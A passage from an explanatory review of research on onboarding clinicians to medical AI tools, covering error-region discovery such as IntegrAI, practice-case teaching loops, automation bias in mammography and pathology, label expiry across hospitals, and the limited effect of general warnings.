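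The researchers also tested whether the regions match real patterns in performance. They simulated an AI and a person with known strengths and weaknesses, such as an AI that was good in daylight and bad on highways, and checked whether IntegrAI recovered those groups. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the result expected by chance, IntegrAI scored 0.02 on road images, 0.07 on everyday photographs and 0.17 on exam questions. The rival methods scored no higher than 0.11 on any task. A region can therefore reduce errors without matching their cause, and a fluent description of it may give users a false idea of why the AI fails. An expert should check each description against new cases before it goes into onboarding material.

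### Why the human comparison matters

Clinicians need to know whether they would do better by following the AI or by relying on their own judgement. A list of the AI's errors is enough for a developer who wants to fix the model, but not for this decision, because a case that is hard for the AI may be even harder for the clinician.

In the hip fracture results, the model was slightly less accurate for patients over 80, so a list of its weaknesses could truthfully include them. But the radiologists were also less accurate for these patients and did worse than the model. A radiologist who read the warning and gave the AI less weight would probably miss more fractures. The trainee in the earlier 100-case example had the same problem with an accurate warning about artefacts. Subtle fractures are a better candidate for a warning because the radiologists did better than the model on them, although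 nine cases are far too few to be sure.

Such differences are likely to be common because people and AI systems fail for different reasons. Liu, Glocker and colleagues report that 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception. For instance, a radiologist may not search the whole image, or may stop looking after finding one abnormality. An AI system processes the whole image every time, but it can be misled by a drain or a skin marking that a doctor would ignore.

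IntegrAI also accounts for what people already do. If radiologists always ignore the AI on blurred images, and are right to, teaching them to do so would bring no gain, so the program would leave that rule out.

Developers can count an AI's errors on thousands of stored images with known diagnoses, but comparing it with people takes up clinicians' time, because they must read the same images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had 4,577 hip X-rays for testing the model but asked the radiologists to read only 400, because they thought busy clinicians couldn't reasonably manage more. In a sample that small, rare groups, which most need a label, have only a handful of cases. A sensible compromise would be to search for the AI's weaknesses in the large set and then ask clinicians to read extra cases from the groups where it seems weak.

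### Small groups and chance patterns

The hip fracture model was wrong on three of six X-rays with abnormal bones. With so few cases, its true error rate on such bones could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. The team also chose this group after seeing the errors, which tends to exaggerate the rate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reply that an audit is meant to discover possible dangers, not prove them. The three errors are a good reason to investigate abnormal bones further, and probably to warn clinicians in the meantime, but listing a "50% error rate" on a card would imply far more certainty than six cases can support.

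Measuring an error rate of about 10% to within three percentage points takes roughly 380 cases. If the condition affects one patient in 100, a hospital would need about 38,000 patients to find that many. Combining attributes leaves even fewer cases in each group. Li and colleagues examined photographs of the eye by seven attributes, including age, camera and focus. If each attribute had only two values, there would be 128 combinations, and 1,000 images would average about eight per combination.

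Searching many groups also produces false patterns. If an AI is equally accurate for everyone and auditors test 20 separate groups at the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The same problem arises when an algorithm picks out the worst group. If an AI is 90% accurate on every kind of case and the algorithm forms 15 random groups of 50, the worst group will typically score about 82%.

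There are several ways to guard against this:

- Researchers can form the groups on one set of cases and measure accuracy on another, as Bissoto and colleagues did.
- They can compare the groups with random ones. Halimi and colleagues did so and found that performance varied more between their groups than between random groups of the same size and mix of diagnoses, sometimes nearly twice as much. Random groups therefore differed quite a lot too.
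- They can check whether errors become steadily more common as cases fit the description better. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for general image recognition, uses this test because a simple division into groups is sensitive to chance fluctuations.

Before putting a label in front of clinicians, developers should ideally confirm it on new patients, with enough cases to measure the error rate.

### When labels expire

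A label describes one version of a system used on one group of patients. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested the hip fracture model on 81 X-rays from Stanford in California, its AUC fell only slightly, from 0.994 to 0.980. But at the cut-off chosen in Adelaide, its sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, which the researchers judged would make the model unusable there. A much lower cut-off restored the sensitivity to about 97% but reduced the specificity from 100% to about 88%. A label from Adelaide describing missed fractures as rare would have been dangerously wrong at Stanford, and changing the cut-off would have made an earlier label inaccurate.

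Updates to the model have a similar effect. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) note in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* that users' understanding of an AI has to change whenever the AI does. If developers retrained the pneumothorax model on more X-rays without drains, clinicians who remembered the old warning might reject its correct answers. A new kind of implant or an unfamiliar disease can also create a failure that was not on any list. Each label should therefore include the software version, the hospital, the date and the number of cases, and hospitals should repeat the tests after an update or a change in their patients.

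### Cases that no label covers

The AI can still fail on a case that matches none of the warnings, though clinicians may assume such a case is safe. The hip model missed a displaced fracture that a person would easily have seen. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found only one such error, so they could not tell whether it belonged to a pattern. A doctor who had learned to watch for abnormal bones and subtle fractures might have been less careful with that X-ray.

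A test that finds no weak groups may also offer little reassurance. *Artificial intelligence-guided clavicle fracture detection on plain radiographs* reports no meaningful differences by the location or displacement of broken collarbones, but it used only 367 X-rays and notes that some groups were small. Labels would be safer if they separated groups for which the model did well in an adequate test from groups that nobody tested. For the hip fracture model, the untested groups would include patients with metal implants, whose X-rays the researchers excluded. The researchers also had no data on race or ethnicity, so they couldn't check whether the model worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups.

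## Does practice on the AI's right and wrong answers teach people when to rely on it?

A radiologist can read that an AI system does badly on hips with abnormal bones and still not remember the warning when she sees such a hip. Practice cases could make these warnings easier to remember.

Mozannar and colleagues built a short course around such cases. It uses the regions that their IntegrAI method finds, each with its rule to use or ignore the AI. Users first try a few cases without the AI and read the Human-AI card. They then take one lesson for each region:

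1. The user sees a case from the region with the AI's answer beside it, and makes a decision. She can press a button to adopt the AI's answer.
2. The software shows whether she was right and whether the AI was right.
3. She learns which wider group the case belongs to. The screen shows a description of the group, the advice to use or ignore the AI there, the accuracy of the AI and of people on the group, and a gallery of examples.

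At the end, users repeat the lessons they got wrong.

The third step is included because a single case fits many descriptions. Suppose a pathologist sees the AI grade a slide too high. The slide is from an elderly man and has crushed tissue and a faint stain. The AI may be weak on crushed tissue, on faint stains or on neither. If she guesses the weakness wrongly, she will doubt the AI on the wrong slides.

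### When users had to find the pattern themselves

In the team's first test, in 2021, users did have to guess. Mozannar and colleagues recruited three groups of 50 US crowdworkers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics, such as soccer or music, and always wrong on the others.

One group of workers took nine lessons. After answering each question, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting examples and the words most typical of the wider group of examples. They then wrote a rule about where to trust the AI, and could reread their rules during a 15-question test.

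Only 25 of the 50 wrote accurate rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that concerned the type of question. For example, someone might write that the AI was good at questions about people when it was good only at those about musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. A second group studied examples with highlighted words but without the contrasting examples or the typical words, and only 14 of those 50 wrote accurate rules.

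The table compares the first group's test scores with those of the third group, which had no lessons. These are F1 scores, which here measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

| Group | All questions | Questions they answered themselves | Questions they left to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 57.6% | 57.6% | 57.8% |
| Nine lessons | 58.2% | 67.6% | 50.7% |
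| Nine lessons, accurate rules | 62.8% | 73.9% | 53.4% |
| Nine lessons, inaccurate rules | 53.5% | 60.6% | 50.0% |

Overall, the lessons made almost no difference. The comparison was somewhat biased against the lessons, because only the workers without them saw the AI's answer before choosing whether to use it.

The last column is the most discouraging. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 questions, so a worker who left questions to it at random would score about 47% on those questions. A worker who left it only the topics it was good at would score close to 100%. Workers with accurate rules scored 53.4%. They had written the rules down and had them in front of them, but often did not follow them.

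The workers did better on the questions they chose to answer themselves, so the lessons may have taught them more about their own strengths than about the AI's. The gap between workers with accurate rules and those with inaccurate ones doesn't settle this, because people who are more careful with a rule are probably more careful on the test too.

### Trials with ready-made descriptions

Half the users had missed the pattern, so the 2023 version of the course described each group for them. Mozannar and colleagues tested it on two tasks with people recruited online. In the first, participants looked for traffic lights in 20 blurred road images. In the second, they answered 15 multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that was already dated by then. Those who took the course had ten lessons before the first task and seven before the second.

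During the test, some participants also saw a message beside the AI's answer whenever a case fell into one of the known regions. The message described the region and recommended either using or ignoring the AI.

| Condition | Road images | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
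| People with AI, after lessons and with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with AI, with recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, after simpler lessons | 80.4% | Not tested |

Lessons raised people's accuracy on road images by 5.4 percentage points, from 77.2% to 82.6%. With about 50 people per group, the gain was just statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). This is the best result so far for this kind of practice, because people who took the lessons did better than either people or the AI alone.

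It's less clear which part of the course helped. The simpler lessons used regions found by a different method, DOMINO, and stopped after the second step, so users got feedback on each case but no description of the wider group. These lessons raised accuracy by 3.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the full lessons did more than make people familiar with the task. But the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, with a margin of error of nearly four points, so practice with feedback alone may have helped just as much.

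The lessons may also have made people better at spotting traffic lights, because they involved judging ten blurred images and learning the answers. People who took the lessons then pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 25.5% of images, compared with 16.5% for people who had no lessons, but the published results don't break these figures down by whether the AI was right. To find out whether people had learned about the AI or about blurred images, the researchers would have needed a group that took the lessons and then worked without the AI.

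On exam questions, the lessons had no measurable effect. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The AI was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so using its answer was usually the right choice anyway. Each GPT-3.5 answer also came with a one-sentence explanation. This often indicated that the model could not tell which answer was right, so users didn't need a lesson to know that its answer was doubtful.

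People given recommendations without lessons were less accurate on exam questions (69.8% compared with 75.0%) and took about six seconds longer per question. Mozannar and colleagues call this a negative effect, but the difference in accuracy was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.101). On road images, the same kind of recommendation was associated with a gain of 4.2 points, which was also not significant. The trials therefore don't establish whether such recommendations help or harm.

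People who had both lessons and recommendations on road images pressed the AI button far more often, on 66.5% of images, and their accuracy of 79.9% was close to the AI's. The messages may have encouraged them to let the AI decide and stop using what they had learned.

All participants read the Human-AI card, including those who took no lessons. The trials therefore measured only what the lessons added to the card, and cannot show whether the card made a difference.

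### Similar past cases for stroke therapists

All these users were laypeople. *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 16 physiotherapists and occupational therapists experienced in stroke rehabilitation. The therapists watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink, and judged the quality of the movement.

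Therapists had asked for benchmarks in the team's earlier interviews, and the new onboarding screen supplied them case by case. For a given patient, it showed the five most similar past cases on a kind of map. A therapist could open each one to see the patient's condition, how well the AI had done and, as a human benchmark, how far therapists had agreed with each other. Unlike in the teaching loop, therapists explored past cases freely instead of committing to an answer and then getting feedback.

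Every therapist used two versions of the system, one with the past cases and one without, in random order. Both versions included a chart of the three movement features that mattered most to the AI's output. The therapists judged eight patients with each version, first alone and then with the AI, which was right on four of the eight.

| Share of decisions made with AI | Without past cases | With past cases |
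|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| Rejected right advice | 5.6% | 5.6% |

Right decisions rose from 88.9% to 89.6%, a difference of about one decision with 16 therapists judging eight patients each. Lee and colleagues put the improvement at 2.7 points in their discussion, but their table shows only 0.7. The therapists also had little room to improve, because they already rejected 89% of the wrong advice without seeing any past cases.

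By the researchers' F1 scores, wrong advice did less harm when therapists had the past cases, lowering their score by 7 points (from 86 to 79) instead of 11 (from 79 to 68). But right advice also helped less, raising the score by 1 point with the past cases and 4 without them. Both differences would appear if therapists simply paid less attention to the AI. The therapists' unaided scores also differed between the two conditions, at 81 in one and 86 in the other.

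The design makes any real effect hard to detect. Half the therapists used the past cases first, and they still knew what they had learned about the AI when they switched to the version without past cases. This would make the two versions look more alike than they are. The AI was also wrong on half the test cases, far more often than its usual performance would suggest, so therapists who had learned from the past cases that it was fairly reliable then saw it do much worse. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they had few participants, one type of model and a single task, and that the interactive display confused some therapists.

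The difference in time was larger. Therapists averaged 45 seconds per assessment with the past cases and 60 seconds without them. Busy clinicians would welcome the time saved, provided it doesn't come from checking less.

### Does it help to see the AI fail?

Outside medicine, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared people who had experienced a system's failures with people who had only been warned about them. Twenty-four engineering students, one of whom was later excluded, supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and proposed a diagnosis.

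The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check the system themselves. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half the students, and the experimenter told them about the misses. For the other half, it caught all ten.

In the test, the aid worked perfectly for nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only read or heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failed to notice in time. The first group seems to have learned from a single real failure what the second had learned in training. In a hospital, that first failure could be a missed cancer, so it would be much better for clinicians to experience it in a practice session.

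The benefit did not extend to wrong diagnoses, a different kind of error. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. According to Bahner and colleagues, an earlier experiment from the same laboratory found the reverse. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system any more closely when the aid raised no alarm.

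A radiologist whose practice set contains only false alarms may therefore learn to question alarms but still accept all-clears, so the set should also include missed tumours. Careful checking does not always prevent people from following wrong advice. A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had first looked up all the information that contradicted it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review of such research, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than the evidence warrants. It is fair to conclude that some bias will remain after training, but not that training is useless, since a fall from 80% to 18% is large even in a small experiment.

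### The risk of rejecting good advice

Clinicians may also overreact to the failures they see. In well-known 2015 work on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make an error tended to avoid it and favour humans instead, as summarised in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020). Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) similarly found, in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, that an automated aid's failures affected users more strongly than a record of reliable work did.

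The harm from such a reaction depends on how accurate the AI is. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), ear specialists and residents made diagnoses from images of the ear, first alone and then with AI. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these, and 379 of those final diagnoses were correct. They rejected it in the other 104, and only 33 of those final diagnoses were correct.

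If onboarding had made these clinicians more suspicious in general, and they had rejected another 40 of the 395 at random, they would have rejected correct advice about 38 times. Showing them failures would have helped only if it had made them suspicious specifically in the 16 cases where they wrongly accepted the AI's answer. This is a good argument for the third step of the teaching loop, in which the user learns what kind of case the AI gets wrong, although the road-image trial could not show that this step adds anything.

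Practice sets can exaggerate how often an AI fails. If the AI is right 90% of the time, ten cases picked at random have a 35% chance of containing no errors, and it takes 29 cases to have a 95% chance of at least one. Developers who want to show errors in a short session therefore have to select them. A clinician who then sees the AI fail on five practice cases out of ten could easily conclude that it is right only half the time. She needs to know that the developers picked the errors, and how accurate the AI is on ordinary patients.

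### Does the order of cases matter?

If early failures put people off, developers could start with cases that the AI gets right. Nourani and colleagues tested the effect of order with 116 people. Some had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, and the others had little or no knowledge of it. All reviewed the same 40 pictures of insects and similar animals, with labels (19 right and 21 wrong) that supposedly came from an AI. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first.

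Participants rated their trust after every five pictures. Those who knew about insects and saw the errors first had lower average trust than everyone else. Those who knew about insects and saw the correct labels first adjusted their trust most as the errors appeared. The order had little effect on the novices, who couldn't recognise many of the errors and kept trusting the system.

Clinicians are trained in their field, like the participants with training in entomology, so this result is some reason to begin with correct answers. But Nourani and colleagues measured trust, and nobody had to make a decision that depended on the labels. The system was also wrong more often than it was right, so low trust was reasonable. An early error from an AI with 95% accuracy might have a different effect.

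*Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012) tested 38 medical residents on eight written cases, each with a suggested diagnosis that did not come from an AI. Half the residents saw four correct suggestions followed by four incorrect ones, and the rest saw the incorrect ones first. Both groups judged the suggestions equally well, but with so few residents and cases, the study could have missed a moderate effect of order.

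Showing only successes is also risky. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists first read ten mammograms with suggestions that were always correct. When wrong suggestions followed, even very experienced readers rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. No group saw errors at the start, so the good first impression may not have caused these mistakes, but the ten correct suggestions did not prepare the radiologists for wrong ones. A sensible practice set would probably start with a few typical successes and introduce failures soon afterwards, though nobody seems to have tested this with clinicians using a medical AI.

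### Can clinicians learn from patients' outcomes?

Onboarding would matter less if clinicians could learn an AI's weaknesses by using it, but for that they need to find out when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this feedback matters. Laypeople answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot which answer to argue for.

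When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had been right so far persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had been wrong. Without the correct answers, they could not tell the two apart. The chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. A radiologist who rarely hears what happened to her patients similarly lacks feedback, although she knows far more about mammograms than these participants knew about their questions.

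*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians correct an AI's errors once they see how their patients fare. The 223 physicians, recruited online, each imagined treating 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether that patient recovered. The labels were wrong, because both groups responded identically.

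In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the treatment worked, and 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated patients. In the second, with 118 physicians, the treatment had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Treatment works: "high" | Treatment works: "low" | Useless treatment: "high" | Useless treatment: "low" |
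|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, they withheld an effective treatment from almost half the patients labelled "low". In the second, they also came to believe that a useless treatment worked. Only the first experiment measured their attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this one was, and neither made a significant difference to how often they gave the treatment. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in laypeople, using labels not attributed to an AI.

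### Why the outcomes did not correct the labels

The physicians' own decisions made the wrong labels look right. In the first experiment, physicians treated an average of 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" patients, so about 65% of the "high" group recovered, compared with about 48% of the "low" group. The "high" patients did better, as the AI had predicted, but only because physicians treated them more often.

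In the second experiment, the two groups recovered equally often overall, but the average physician would still have seen misleading numbers:

| AI's label | Treated and recovered | Treated, did not recover | Untreated and recovered | Untreated, did not recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 16 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Low sensitivity | 8 | 3 | 13 | 6 |

She saw about 16 "high" patients recover after treatment but only 8 "low" patients, which seemed to support the labels. But the treatment was useless, because about 70% of patients in every group recovered with or without it. To discover this, she had to keep count of eight kinds of event over 60 patients and notice the untreated patients who recovered.

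Jones and colleagues' participants had an easier task than the physicians. They learned from each correct answer, at once, whether the chatbot had been right. The physicians could learn almost nothing from a single recovery, because the patient might have recovered without the treatment, and they never saw what would have happened if they had decided differently.

The physicians' task was also harder than real practice in some ways. They had no symptoms, test results or medical history to check the AI's label against. They knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, and as *Doctors vs. Algorithms* acknowledges, they probably assumed that somebody had validated it. Doctors with research training might have experimented more, for instance by treating patients in both groups equally often. The averages also don't show how many physicians recognised that the labels were misleading. The experiments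 are good evidence that outcomes alone may not correct a wrong classification, but they can't show how often this happens in hospitals.

Feedback in hospitals is selective in much the same way. If the AI raises a false alarm and the radiologist recalls the woman, a biopsy or further imaging soon reveals the mistake. If the AI misses a cancer and the radiologist agrees with the all-clear, the error may not be discovered for years, and the radiologist may never hear of it. She would then learn from experience to distrust alarms and trust all-clears, whatever the true error rates were.

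A practice set avoids this because it has a correct answer for every case, so a clinician who recalls a healthy woman or clears one with cancer learns of her mistake. At the end, the software could also show how often she and the AI were right on each kind of case, which the physicians failed to count. *Do as AI say* (2021), an experiment with physicians, suggested a similar phase of curated test cases to demonstrate an AI's strengths and weaknesses, and called the design of such a phase an open research question. Lee and colleagues' study of 16 therapists is a first step towards an answer, but nobody appears to have compared clinicians who had the full teaching loop with a group who did not.

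## Does knowing that AI can err protect clinicians from its errors?

Many clinicians will start using an AI system without any practice cases. They may instead take a general course on AI, or only be told that the system makes mistakes. In recent studies, clinicians who knew that AI can err still missed many of its errors. However, few researchers have compared clinicians who received a course or a warning with those who did not.

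### How much harm does wrong advice do?

The largest recent effect comes from the mammography experiment mentioned earlier, in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on cancers that the AI missed (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026, *Automation bias in action*). The readers came from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the same 60 mammograms twice, the second time with a commercial AI tool that marked every region it scored 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion.

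Forty of the mammograms showed cancer. The AI marked 26 of these cancers, missed 14, and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer. The median reader found ten of the 14 missed cancers without the AI, but only five or six with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the result shows what happens when a tool misses a cancer, not how often a tool does so in screening.

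Readers coped much better with false alarms. On those 14 mammograms, median specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie reproduces one of them, on which the AI marked three regions with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a region for recall when reading alone, and two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured readers.

A simpler explanation for both changes could be that readers became less willing to recall anyone in the second round. They would then have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, whatever they thought of the AI. The design cannot rule this out, because everyone read without AI first and no group read the images twice without it. One way to check would be to see whether sensitivity also fell on the 26 cancers that the AI marked, as it would if readers were generally reluctant to recall.

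The eye-tracking results suggest that readers searched a little less with AI. On the cancers the AI missed, they fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second, down from 0.47 without AI. It is hard to say how much of the lost sensitivity such a small change could explain.

The abstract gives no details of what readers learned about the tool beforehand. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that these readers had little experience of reading with AI. The experiment therefore shows how experienced readers can respond to a missed cancer, but not whether a warning would have helped them.

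An AI tool can cause such errors and still be useful overall. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports that in the RSNA experiment with 150 mammograms, the radiologists' average AUC was higher with AI than without it.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a similar mixture of benefit and harm among 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 images were tumour cells, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. Laboratories use such estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common method.

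In 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI (7%), an expert who had been right without AI gave a wrong answer that matched the AI's. The 560 include all the judgements in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so the risk to an initially correct expert who received wrong advice was higher than 7%.

Experts also moved to the AI's side of the 25% line in 29 cases where the AI was right. So when they crossed the line to agree with it, they were wrong more often than right. Yet on average, their estimates were closer to the true percentage with AI than without it. Both can be true because an estimate can improve a lot, for example from 80% to 60%, without changing the decision, while a small change near 25% can reverse it.

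Some of the 38 reversals might have happened without AI. An expert who estimates 24% one day could easily say 27% two weeks later, and nobody repeated the task unaided to measure this. The figure is still a reasonable rough estimate of the harm, and it falls within the 6% to 11% range that Rosbach and colleagues cite from older studies in other medical fields.

### Courses and warnings

Physicians trained in AI can still do badly when its advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

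The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

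The course did not make these physicians immune to bad advice, but it may have helped them. Every participant had taken it, so there was no untrained group to compare them with.

Following wrong advice also accounts for only part of the 14 points, because the comparison group received correct advice on all six cases. A physician who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have had less help than that group on three cases, and would probably have scored lower for that reason alone. The trial would have needed a third group, working without AI, to separate the harm of wrong advice from the lack of correct advice.

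McKnight's Senior Living reports that in an older experiment, clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of written cases correctly without AI, and that systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding explanations to the biased predictions reduced the loss to 9.1 points, but this improvement was not significant.

Medical students also had trouble telling whether AI had influenced them for better or worse, even after a lecture on its capabilities and limitations. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year students attended the lecture, ranked the possible diagnoses for one case, used an AI chatbot, and ranked them again. Sixty-five became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. They had noticed that it changed their minds, but their ratings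 did not show whether the change was for the better. Again, the study had no comparison group without the lecture.

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing warnings directly. The researchers recruited 92 radiologists, mostly from Iran and the rest from Europe, to read 15 mammograms. Before starting, some watched a video in which experts explained the pitfalls and limitations of medical AI. Others watched a video about its benefits, a video covering both, or no video.

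The radiologists scored each breast for suspicion on a standard five-point scale, with suggestions that the researchers had written but presented as coming from a real AI. Eight of the 30 suggestions were deliberately wrong, six of them by only one point. Radiologists gave the correct score 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Their errors did not differ significantly between the video groups. Overall they were correct 64% of the time, less than the 73% they would have achieved by copying every suggestion.

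This is fairly weak evidence against relying on a short warning. The 92 radiologists were spread over seven groups of about 13, three of which took part in a separate test of explanations, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. The researchers also balanced the errors between left and right breasts and between scores that were too high and too low, so there was probably no pattern that radiologists could have learned from a video.

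Research on longer courses is also thin. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. It found one in which education about AI did not change clinicians' trust, and two that measured how knowledge of AI related to performance. One of those two found no effect and the other found a harmful one. These are far too few to conclude that AI education is useless, and a course may have other aims, such as teaching clinicians to write better prompts.

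### Does it help to know one particular system?

A general course covers the kinds of mistake that AI systems make. Onboarding for a particular system can also show users that system's own mistakes. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) tested such onboarding with 20 physicians from seven Dutch hospitals, nearly all of them radiologists or radiology residents.

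The AI looked for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on CT scans. The tutorial used three scans to show an obvious cancer, false alarms and nodules that the AI had missed. Half the physicians received only this information. The other half also answered four questions about what the AI could do and got feedback on their answers. Everyone then assessed seven new scans, first alone and then with the AI.

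The tutorial did teach physicians about the system, raising their average score on an 11-question test of its capabilities and limitations from 5.7 to 8.6. Scores did not rise further after the seven scans, which suggests that the tutorial taught things that a short period of use would not have. The added questions did not significantly affect what physicians learned or how often they changed their assessments.

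Physicians gave the correct follow-up advice in 94 of 140 assessments alone and in 100 with the AI. After seeing its output, they corrected seven wrong recommendations and changed one correct recommendation to a wrong one. This is a good balance, but we can't tell whether the tutorial contributed to it, because no group used the AI without one. All the scans came from patients with lung cancer, so the test could not show whether physicians would have resisted a false alarm about a healthy patient.

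System-specific onboarding looks more promising than a general warning because it gives clinicians something to look for. However, Ewals and colleagues' results show better knowledge of the AI but do not show better decisions about when to follow it.

### Why a warning is hard to apply to one patient

A general warning applies equally to every patient. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the AI gave 892 all-clears, one of which was wrong. A doctor who knows that some all-clears are wrong can only find that one by checking all 892 as carefully as she would without AI. She would lose much of the time the AI was supposed to save, and she would probably struggle to stay alert after several hundred correct all-clears.

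The pathologists in Cai and colleagues' interviews pointed out that false alarms are easier to check than missed tumours. This may help explain why the mammography readers handled false alarms so much better.

Clinicians can respond to a general doubt about AI by adopting one policy for everybody. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, observed some doing this when they asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating real patient cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers identified four patterns of behaviour:

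- Ignore: the AI's recommendation affected none of the clinician's decisions.
- Rely: the clinician accepted at least part of the recommendation in every decision.
- Consider: the clinician either accepted or overrode each recommendation as a whole.
- Negotiate: the clinician weighed the parts separately, and followed some while changing or delaying others.

Clinicians who ignored the AI treated its advice the same way for every patient, and those who relied on it largely did too. Calibrated trust would have to vary with the patient. A warning might lead a clinician who relies on the AI to ignore it instead, which would protect patients from its bad advice but also deprive them of its good advice.

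Negotiation is more flexible, but it is difficult to evaluate. Suppose the AI recommends more fluid and a vasopressor, and the doctor gives the fluid but delays the vasopressor. She has neither followed nor rejected the advice, so her decision does not fit the two-by-two table of reliance. The AI also estimated the value of particular combinations of doses. If she accepts only part of a combination, she chooses a treatment that the AI did not recommend and whose effect may be quite different.

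Nobody could say which of the four patterns was best for patients, because doctors often disagree about how to treat sepsis and cannot know how a patient would have fared on another dose. Ignoring the AI may have been sensible, because the model had learned from past patients' records, its recommendations often differed from what bedside clinicians thought right, and nobody had yet tested it prospectively on patients. When the researchers added explanations, clinicians became more confident in the AI but did not appear to agree with its recommendations more often.

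### Experience, attitudes and time pressure

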